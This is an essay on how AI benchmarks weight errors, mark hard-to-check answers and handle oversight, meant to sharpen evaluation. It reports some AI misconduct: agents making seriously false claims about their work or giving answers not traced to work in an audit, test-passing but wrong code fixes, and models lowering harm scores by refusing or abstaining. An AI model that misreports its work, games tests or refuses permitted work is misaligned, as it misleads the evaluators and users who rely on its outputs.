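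*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied the measure to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The main score was the average harm over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model.

Ranking the models by their worst 5% instead of their overall average swaps only one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper says that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold on the worst prompts, but its published summary doesn't support this. No two models with averages within 10% of each other differed by more than about 13% on the worst prompts. The models also differed more on their averages, where the highest was nearly 14 times the lowest, than on their worst 5%, where the highest was 5 times the lowest.

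The measure could still be useful for setting a limit. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose worst cases are too harmful and comparing the rest on other grounds. They warn that a model can get a low harm score by refusing or deflecting, so evaluators also need to measure whether the model helps.

### Weights from prices and severity

Prices are attractive as weights because someone other than the evaluator has already set them. *SWE-Lancer*, an OpenAI benchmark, uses 1,400 real freelance programming tasks worth $1 million in total. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) follows its approach with artificial tasks based on job postings, with an average predicted price of $306, and reports each model's earnings alongside its success rate. Because these prices are predictions, the earnings are less informative than those from real jobs.

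The first Remote Labor Index results, from October 2025, show what real prices do to a ranking. The projects cost $143,991 in total.

| Agent | Projects completed | Value of those projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Grok 4 falls from joint second to fourth when projects are weighted by price. This is weak evidence about the agents, because each percentage represents only two to six projects and one more success could reverse the order. The overall drop in scores is more informative. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value. The projects it completed were worth about $290 on average, compared with $633 for all projects.

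A job's price is a reasonable guide to $B$, since clients don't normally pay more for a job than it is worth, but it is a poor guide to $L$. A sign giving a lift's maximum load is cheap to produce, but a wrong number on it could kill someone. Prices also depend on what clients can afford, so weighting by price would give a rich company's brochure more weight than a poor parent's leaflet. It can also make scores erratic. Half of the index's projects cost $200 or less and some cost over $10,000, so one expensive project can account for about 7% of the total.

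Severity weights are meant to measure harm directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) suggests that they would add information that an error rate lacks. It rated the mistakes of 21 open models on a scale from 0 to 4, where a wrong date might be near the bottom and an invented court ruling near the top. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different proportions of severe errors. A buyer who compared such a pair on accuracy alone would miss the difference in severity.

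The most developed severity weights come from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with ten variants of each. Three doctors rated every plausible action for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A system can err by recommending something harmful or leaving out something the patient needs. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

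Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. The benchmark also estimates what would happen if the doctor did nothing, which is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to measuring $V_0$. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems tested. For a patient with no access to a specialist, even the weakest system might be better than no advice. A patient who could see a specialist next week has a much better alternative than doing nothing, so comparing the system with doing nothing would overstate its value to that patient.

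Wu and colleagues weighted a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, but nobody measured whether it is 24 times as bad. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest set at which small adjustments hardly changed the ranking of models. This makes the ranking robust, but it doesn't show that the weights match the harm. The weights also ignore checkability, although omissions are harder to notice than contradictions. If we use the catch rates that Park and colleagues found for missing steps and contradictions, and keep the shopkeeper's other figures, an omission would deserve about 1.7 times the weight of an equally severe contradiction.

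Other benchmarks use simpler scales. *IatroBench* gives a weight of 4 to medical emergencies where minutes matter, between 3 and 3.5 to most medication and mental health crises, and 1 to control questions. Three of its main findings hold with or without the weights. *HALF* (2025), which tests models for unfairness, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use at 3, 2 and 1, and lets users move an area to a different level. Translation, for example, becomes severe when the text is a patient's instructions, so the parent's leaflet would count for more than the lyrics of a Korean song.

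*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models give people advice they can act on in their circumstances. It avoids choosing a weight for harm by reporting harm separately from its overall score. Its developers feared that fluent writing would make up for unsafe advice in a combined score. Among the more capable of the 15 models, capability scores differed by more than a point, while harm scores were all between 2.6 and 3.1. Averaging the two would have made the most capable models look safer than they were.

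### Automating within an error tolerance

An organisation can also set a maximum error rate and ask how much work it can delegate without exceeding it. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) develops a method for this. One AI model answers a question, and a second scores the answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The system releases the answer if its score is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a human expert. Before deployment, experts mark a sample of the answers the system would release. The method approves a release rule only if these marks provide strong evidence that the rule's error rate is below the maximum.

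Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with a tolerance of 5% and at most a 10% chance of approving an unsafe rule. The model was right 53.6% of the time on its first attempt and 88.65% after ten rounds, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the tolerance. Waiting for five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 out of 1 also exceeded it, since this released 76.9% of the answers and 5.72% of those were wrong.

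The new method automated an average of 2.50% of the questions with 1,000 expert marks and 24.17% with 5,000. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases. The system was the same each time, and a single rule, which required a perfect score from the checking model, could safely automate 25% of the questions. The evidence was strong enough to approve that rule in 3 of 30 trials with 1,000 marks and in 29 of 30 with 5,000.

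On a harder set of 1,676 questions, which mostly required several steps of calculation, the same rule would have released 18.3% of the answers, with an error rate of 1.48%. But even 800 expert marks weren't enough to approve the rule in any trial at a 5% tolerance. At 10%, they were enough in 22 of 30 trials. Proving that a system is safe takes many more marks when its error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation, the number needed rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap between the error rate and the limit shrank from five percentage points to one.

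A tolerance is one minus the required accuracy, so the delegation formula can help set it. The shopkeeper could tolerate an error rate of 41% on contracts she can check and 10% on those she can't. If nobody checks the released answers and managing without the system is worth nothing, a 5% tolerance makes sense when an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. An organisation with experts available has a good alternative to delegation and should set a lower tolerance. The parent has no expert to take over rejected questions, so a system that withholds most of its answers may be safe but is of little use.

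The error rate among released answers is also an average. A rule could meet a 5% tolerance because most of the answers it releases are easy, yet fail far more often on a small subset. Setting a separate tolerance for each subset would prevent this, but every subset would need its own expert marks. The result on the harder questions suggests that getting those marks would be expensive.

### Who chooses the weights?

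One objection is that weights are subjective. Wu and colleagues say so about their own harm ratings, which came mainly from specialists at academic medical centres. An error counted as severe only if three doctors agreed that it was. This limits any one doctor's influence but doesn't remove the assumptions they share, and a patient might rank the same harms differently.

Equal weights are also a choice, though, and often one that is harder to defend. They treat an error the shopkeeper is sure to notice as if it did as much damage as one she will act on. Publishing the weights lets readers dispute judgements like this, which a plain average hides.

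Disagreement about the weights also matters only if it changes which system comes out ahead. With the test's original proportions, System B overtakes System A once a hard-to-check case counts for more than 1.35 times as much as any other. The shopkeeper's figures, which put the cost of an undetected error at £1,000, gave a ratio of 4.1. The ratio would be 2.3 at £300 and 7.2 at £10,000, so B wins in all three cases. Someone who delegated everything would prefer A only if they believed that acting on a wrong answer cost less than about £83, which is less than a right answer is worth.

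The answer won't always be this clear. In AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus ranks above Claude 4.5 Haiku with a penalty of 1 but below it with a penalty of 3. A tester who tries several sets of weights can report the penalty at which the order changes. Buyers then only have to decide whether their own penalty would be higher or lower than that.

A second objection is that developers will learn to exploit the weights. A system that declined every question in AA-Omniscience would have ranked fourth of the 36 models despite being useless. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions, but developers weren't yet training for this score. Moon's results show that one line in a prompt can make a model abstain often without making it any better at judging when to abstain. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model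 abstains, whether it responds to the stated threshold and which questions it answers.

Scores that punish omissions can be gamed by recommending everything. When Wu and colleagues penalized answers longer than the experts' longest answer, the ranking barely changed. They also kept 70% of their cases private. When they deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers to them, both did almost perfectly on those cases and much worse on the private ones. AA-Omniscience also has private questions, and Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores across 86 models in October 2026. Evaluators can therefore publish the weights and still keep the questions secret.

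Even when the test questions are secret, a developer or benchmark builder can choose the weights after seeing the results. With enough sets of weights to choose from, almost any good model can come first under one of them. The best protection is to publish the main set before testing begins, along with the alternatives the testers intend to try.

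## How can accuracy be tested where answers are hard to check?

The shopkeeper's foreign-language contracts deserve about four times the weight of the others because she can't check a summary of them. A tester who includes them has to find someone who can. A translator may be enough for a contract, but specialists may disagree about a difficult diagnosis or a long legal argument, or need hours to find the right answer. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing edits that a model could undo, but most work can't be reversed in this way.

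Wrong marks make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose a marker rejects a share $r$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. A system with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$M = a(1-r) + (1-a)f = f + (1-r-f)\,a,$$

so any difference between two systems shrinks by the factor $1-r-f$. If the marker made each kind of mistake 30% of the time, Systems A and B would score 46% and 62% on the hard-to-check cases instead of 40% and 80%, and the gap would fall from 40 points to 16. At 50% each, the two systems would score the same. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use the same factor to describe how faulty checkers slow the training of AI models.

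### Later outcomes and expert panels

Sometimes the right answer emerges later, and a tester can compare the system's answer with it. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a skin lesion was malignant. But doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless to them, so a test based on biopsies leaves out many of the cancers they overlooked.

The recorded outcome can also be wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt collection cases in Los Angeles, all of which the court had decided for the collector. A system that approved every request would have matched the record in every case. But the researchers' audit found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on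 each case, and few defendants respond to point out mistakes.

Worledge and colleagues therefore made their own answer key. Three trained law students checked each case independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the researchers counted the majority view on each legal requirement as correct. On the five requirements that some cases failed, pairs of students agreed between 88% and 97% of the time. If the students made mistakes independently, 88% agreement would mean each was right about 94% of the time and a majority of three about 99% of the time. The majority's actual accuracy is probably lower, because students who follow the same guidelines are likely to share some mistakes.

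Expert votes are much less useful when the experts barely agree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with advanced degrees compared pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five people judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but the study used only ten pairs, and this level of agreement doesn't show that either the judge or the experts were right.

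Reviewers in *BenGER* (2026) marked solutions to German legal problems without seeing each other's marks. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average. The AI grader's marks were almost identical to the reviewers' on average, but this average also hid a weakness on AI-written solutions, which are the ones that need marking in a benchmark. In a stricter comparison with one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a reviewer only on human-written solutions. The study had only five reviewers, so this is weak evidence.

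Some questions cover so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each expert can rule something out. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from these exclusions. In a simple case, each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. When a system answers wrongly, it picks the excluded option a third of the time, so a system that picks excluded options on 5% of the questions is wrong on about 15% of them. Multiplying by three also triples the effect of chance, so this method needs many more questions than an ordinary answer key would for the same precision.

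### Planted errors and machine-checked proofs

Testers can also start with a correct answer and add mistakes to it. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted mistakes that should lower the grade by a chosen number of marks out of seven. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their grades were within one mark of each other for 85% of the solutions and identical for 58%. None of the 20 AI models tested matched the expert grades as closely as the experts matched each other.

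Planting errors shows how well a checker catches mistakes, but not how often a system makes them. The planted errors in *EduPanel* changed the AI's ratings by at least two points, so the experiment couldn't show whether the experts would notice smaller errors. *Variation in Verification* found that AI checkers were far less likely to catch errors made by strong models than errors made by weak ones. A checker that does well on errors planted by hand, or copied from an older model, may therefore do worse on a new model's errors.

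In mathematics, a computer can check the answer. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows, but someone must first translate the question into a formal statement. Suppose a tester wants proof that a booking program never gives two people the same room, but the formal statement accidentally covers only days without bookings. Lean would accept a proof of that statement even if the program double-booked every room. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks. It reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them confirmed mechanically, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

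Running a program against tests is a weaker check, because it covers only the situations the tests include. Another study in the survey used an automated attacker on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. For 28.5% of those tasks, the attacker found a fix that passed the tests even though it was already known to be wrong. Neither proofs nor tests can show whether a summary of a lease left out an important clause.

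### Can people supervise a model that knows more than they do?

If experts can't grade every hard case, perhaps ordinary people can do it with a model's help. Researchers can test this with sandwiching, an experimental design that Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the model to do the task as reliably as they can without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results. A method that works in this test might also work on tasks where even experts can't judge the answers.

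*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simplified version of such a test. People answered MMLU questions and questions about a 5,000-word story, with only five minutes per question for the story. They could question a chat model as much as they liked.

| | MMLU | Timed story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
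| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, which is encouraging. But the experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts, and it showed participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody can do that when the right answers are unknown. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on the stories.

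*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model about an MMLU question were less likely to get it right. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would be enough to beat both the model alone and people alone without anyone detecting an error, but it would stop working once models could answer every question that people could.

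Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which most participants knew little about. In the first of two experiments, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by always copying the model. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but it didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy.

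In the second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers, which were also 75% right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They got 73% to 74% right. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because finding support for any part of an answer made all of it seem more credible. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer got 73% right, and two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one. The models date from 2023 and every question had two options, but the result is a reason not to show markers the system's answer before they have formed their own view.

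AI help may work better when people can check it against documents. Worledge and colleagues gave law students an AI assistant that highlighted the relevant passages in court files. In a trial with 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. But outperforming unaided people is an easier standard, and Recchia and colleagues' participants also met it.

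*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching to software. Non-experts try to get a model to build what they want, and the researchers compare the results with those produced under expert supervision. They chose not to judge complete programs, because reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise and coding faults can obscure whether the model understood the request. Even the experts' part of the experiment therefore becomes difficult on realistic work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

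### AI graders on difficult answers

Experts are expensive, so many benchmarks use an AI model to mark answers. This works well when the model has the right answer to compare with. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 marked answers to mathematics questions using an answer key. It agreed with fixed rules on 99.31% of the 70,431 answers that the rules could also mark.

Without an answer key, a checker's accuracy depends much more on how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI checker rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter. On cases as hard as that last quarter, this checker would give System A a score of 20% and System B 41%, even if it never accepted a wrong answer. The checker also caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

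Small models can grade difficult answers very poorly. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), the best of five small models correctly graded only 16.6% of the hardest fifth of students' answers. However, the difficulty estimates seem to come from the graders' own mistakes, which would make a steep fall in accuracy on the hardest answers inevitable.

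AI graders can be too lenient or too harsh. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives examples of AI graders giving too much credit to mathematical solutions with a plausible approach or a correct final answer, sometimes after identifying the student's key error. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an AI grader often found the same mistakes as the human graders but deducted more points for them. On a later part of one problem, the AI grader agreed with the human graders 33.3% of the time, while two groups of human graders agreed with each other 93.3% of the time.

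Double-checking only the cases that people consider hard will miss some of these failures. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that some summaries were easy for people to judge but hard for AI graders. Features of the text and of the system that wrote it partly predicted which ones, so a tester could send the likely ones to a person. Adding AI graders helps less than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. By one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models were worth about two independent votes.

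A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the score by solving the formula above for $a$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version of this correction that can use different error rates for different parts of a test. That matters because the error rates on easy cases would give the wrong correction for hard ones. The tester still needs experts to mark some hard cases, but only enough to measure the grader's error rates.

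### How wrong answer keys distort hard questions

Even when a question has an answer key, the key may be wrong. Suppose 20 questions in a test of 1,000 have wrong keys, and a strong system answers 98% of all the questions correctly. It loses about 20 marks for real mistakes and another 20 for correct answers marked wrong. Its score falls only from 98% to 96%, but about half of its apparent mistakes aren't real. A subset of the 50 questions that strong systems failed most often could include all 20 faulty ones, and a perfect system would then score 60% on it.

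*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to find such questions from the pattern of results. On a sound question, systems with high total scores should be right more often than those with low ones. If the answer key is wrong, strong systems tend to agree on the right answer and lose the mark, while weaker ones sometimes gain it by choosing the key's wrong answer. Truong and colleagues prove that if one ability explains all the results, as in the one-parameter version of item response theory, success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another. They therefore flag questions whose average correlation with the rest of the test is unusually low.

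Reviewers inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found flaws in up to 84% of them. Some medical questions referred to photographs that weren't there. In a Thai exam, the software that read the scanned page had turned the numeral seven in the correct option into a three. On GSM8K, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Corrections to GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest.

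The method needs a varied group of systems, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can't detect a wrong answer key if every system gives the same answer. The method can also flag a valid question because it tests an ability the rest of the benchmark doesn't. If only a few questions test whether a system detects missing clauses, and the systems that are good at this are poor at everything else, those questions will look faulty. A tester who deleted flagged questions without expert review could remove the subset that matters.

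### Do recorded passes hold up?

A correct key doesn't guarantee that a system earned its marks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, audited results from two benchmarks for AI agents in October 2026. They applied four checks to each recorded pass:

- Does the benchmark's own marking program still give a pass when it marks the saved work again?
- Did the agent's answer come from work that the saved record shows?
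- Did the agent avoid making a seriously false claim about what it had done?
- Do five repeated runs all get the same result (pass, partial or fail)?

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-marking | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced to work | 31 | 19 |
| Seriously false claim | 7 | 12 |
| Results varied between runs | 20 | 68 |
| Passed all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

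Some passes failed several checks, so the rows add up to more than the total.

A correct answer could still fail a check, because an agent may have solved a task properly once and failed it on another run. The researchers also counted passes as failures when they couldn't re-run the marking program, but leaving those out raises the share of confirmed passes on Agents' Last Exam only to 25.7%. The numbers are too small to rank the agents. Claude Opus 5 had the best result on that benchmark, with 8 of its 20 passes confirmed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 61%.

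The tracing check would usually miss an invented answer that an agent hid inside a program. Sediqin and colleagues tested the check by inserting the right answer, without any work to support it, into runs it had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs where the answer appeared directly in the output, but only 2 of 45 where a program had written it there.

When runs were repeated on Agents' Last Exam, the average scores changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a pass on a particular task was poor evidence that the agent would pass it again. In the repeated runs, agents tended to score lower on tasks with a recorded pass and higher on tasks with a recorded failure.

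### How many cases are enough?

Careful marking is expensive, so the hard-to-check subset is often small. If a system gets 40% of 50 cases right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 50}$, or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true accuracy could be about 14 points higher or lower. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

A test with no errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. For 50 cases, that chance is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%, so a clean result is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more at the same 5% level takes about 300 cases with no errors, or about 470 with one error.

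*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the EU's AI Act and used an AI grader to mark the answers. A person reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with all of them. That is good evidence against an error rate of 20%, but it doesn't rule out one of 5%. The sample mixed ordinary verdicts with ones where the grader had failed an answer or given inconsistent marks. If about half came from each group, the error rate in either could be as high as 11%.

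These calculations assume that the marker catches every error. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors. If a marker did no better on real errors, finding none in 300 cases would rule out only error rates above about 2.3%.

### Testing more of the cases that matter

A tester with a limited budget can mark a higher proportion of the important subset than of the other cases, and correct for this afterwards. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases, of which 500 are hard to check, and can pay experts to mark 400. A simple random sample would include about 20 hard-to-check cases. The office could instead mark 200 of each kind.

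| | Ordinary | Hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 9,500 | 500 |
| Cases marked | 200 | 200 |
| Right answers | 190 (95%) | 80 (40%) |
| Cases that each marked case represents | 47.5 | 2.5 |

The sample has 270 right answers out of 400, or 67.5%. This is far too low as an estimate for all 10,000 cases, because half of the sample is hard to check, compared with only 5% of all cases. The office corrects for this by multiplying each right answer by the number of cases it represents, which gives 190 × 47.5 + 80 × 2.5 = 9,225 right answers out of 10,000, or about 92%.

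With a random sample, the margin of error on the hard-to-check cases would have been about 21 points. Including 200 of these cases reduces it to about 7 points, while the margin on the overall score grows only from about 2.6 points to 2.9.

Before it draws the sample, the office has to decide which cases count as hard to check. Deciding this in advance also avoids the false alarms that come from searching many subsets afterwards.

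Evaluators can also use the same marks to estimate accuracy on a different mix of cases. If 40% of delegated work were hard to check, the system's accuracy would be 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 40 = 73%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With the random sample, the margin would be about 9 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty would come from its 20 hard-to-check cases.

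## When is a plain average good enough, and what should be reported beside it?

Having experts mark 200 hard-to-check cases is expensive, so testers will want to know when they can skip it. A plain average needs no subset labels or estimates of harm, and buyers can compare two averages at a glance. It is also the most precise figure a test can give, because it uses every case.

An average over a fixed test is also fairly hard to tailor, because a developer who dislikes the result can't improve it by changing how much each case counts. The developer can still choose which tests to announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) say in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place for establishing what models can do, and that developers highlight selected benchmarks there. Two companies'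 averages also may not be comparable. Epoch AI found that the software testers build around a model has a huge effect on results in tests of AI agents, especially for weaker models.

### Rankings can hold when scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine says he considers them broken but fixable. His book on the subject is *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). An essay with the same title, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why he thinks benchmarks have worked.

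He answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracies don't. CIFAR-10 contains tiny images in ten classes, yet popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, the much bigger dataset behind the advances in image recognition of the 2010s. Researchers also built ImageNot from noisy web images, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

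ExploitBench, a recent cybersecurity test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, shows the same pattern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5%, both without the safeguards that apply in normal use. Because the models might have seen these flaws before, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The first test correctly identified the stronger model, but anyone who took 100% to mean that Astra wouldn't fail was badly misled, whether the drop came from earlier exposure or from harder flaws.

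Hardt's evidence gives only limited support here because researchers in the ImageNot experiment retrained each design on the new images. The result shows that better designs stayed better after retraining, but a hospital that buys a finished model doesn't retrain it for patients without chest drains.

The other reason comes from Hardt himself, who says that the stability of the ImageNet era doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, which are now the standard way to test language models. Models have also had different amounts of practice on material like the test, so a worse model may score higher because it practiced more. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. And when a benchmark combines rankings from different tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

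Adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two others when they are scored by average rank. Suppose model P beats model Q on two tasks out of three. P's average rank is 1.33 and Q's is 1.67, so P leads. Now add two weak models that trail both on the first two tasks but fall between Q and P on the third. P drops from second to fourth on that task, its average rank becomes 2, and Q leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Plain average accuracy avoids this problem because each model's score depends only on its own answers.

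### If one ability explained everything

Whether an average also ranks models correctly on a small subset depends on how many separate abilities the models have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to try to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It applies the two-parameter version of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination.

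If this formula were exactly right for subsets too, the more capable model would score higher on every one of them. Any set of weights would give the same order, so the weights wouldn't matter when choosing a model. A pair like the invented Systems A and B couldn't exist, because A is better than B on routine cases but worse on hard-to-check ones.

But the failures would still be there. For example, two systems with capabilities of 2 and 1 might take a test that is 95% easy cases (difficulty −2) and 5% hard ones (difficulty 3), with a discrimination of 1 for every case.

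| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Headline score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger system | 98.2% | 26.9% | 94.6% |
| Weaker system | 95.3% | 11.9% | 91.1% |

The headline score picks the better system for the hard cases, and that system fails 73% of them.

Ho and colleagues' formula explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because it used the same scores to place the models on its scale. In a better test, Ho and colleagues checked whether the scale could predict METR's time horizons, which it wasn't built from. They used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate capability to horizon, and for the remaining models this relation explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%,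 so pooling many averages seems to capture something general.

On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Their scale also has arbitrary weights, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

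Epoch AI, where several of these researchers work, also compared 17 benchmarks with one another. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. That is good agreement for tests of such different things, but it would still be risky for a buyer to choose a model for legal work based on a coding test.

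The risk is probably higher for the models a buyer has to choose between. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are correlated across a whole school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but hardly at all within one class. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year.

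### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for combinations of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first combination captures about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it is in effect a general capability score. The second is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models rank high on it if they are good at agent tasks and poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The remaining combinations looked like noise.

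The post describes two worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so raising it makes the model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

How much an average hides failures depends heavily on whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. In the deep world, the average would predict how models rank even on work nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it would do so only for work developers had paid attention to, so models might get better at noticing a clause missing from a lease slowly or not at all, even while every published score went up.

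Epoch AI's post leans slightly towards the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics and because developers spend heavily on specialised training data. It admits that this evidence is weak. The obvious test would be an unusual benchmark that developers hadn't prepared for, but outsiders don't know which benchmarks those are. The existing correlations can't settle the question because they come from work that people have already turned into benchmarks, and benchmark builders tend to favour work that is easy to mark.

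### Choosing a system and deciding whether to delegate

Someone choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better. A plain average will usually show this if one system is well ahead, the work resembles the test, and mistakes are about equally serious on every kind of case. A programmer who runs automatic tests on everything a model writes is in roughly this position, as is a researcher who wants to know whether this year's models are better than last year's. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting by difficulty mostly reproduced the plain ranking, which suggests that the order is often robust, although long jobs changed it for some models.

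Someone deciding whether to delegate a case needs to know the error rate on similar cases, not just which system is best. The shopkeeper needed 90% accuracy before it made sense to delegate a foreign-language contract, and the better of two systems may fall short of that.

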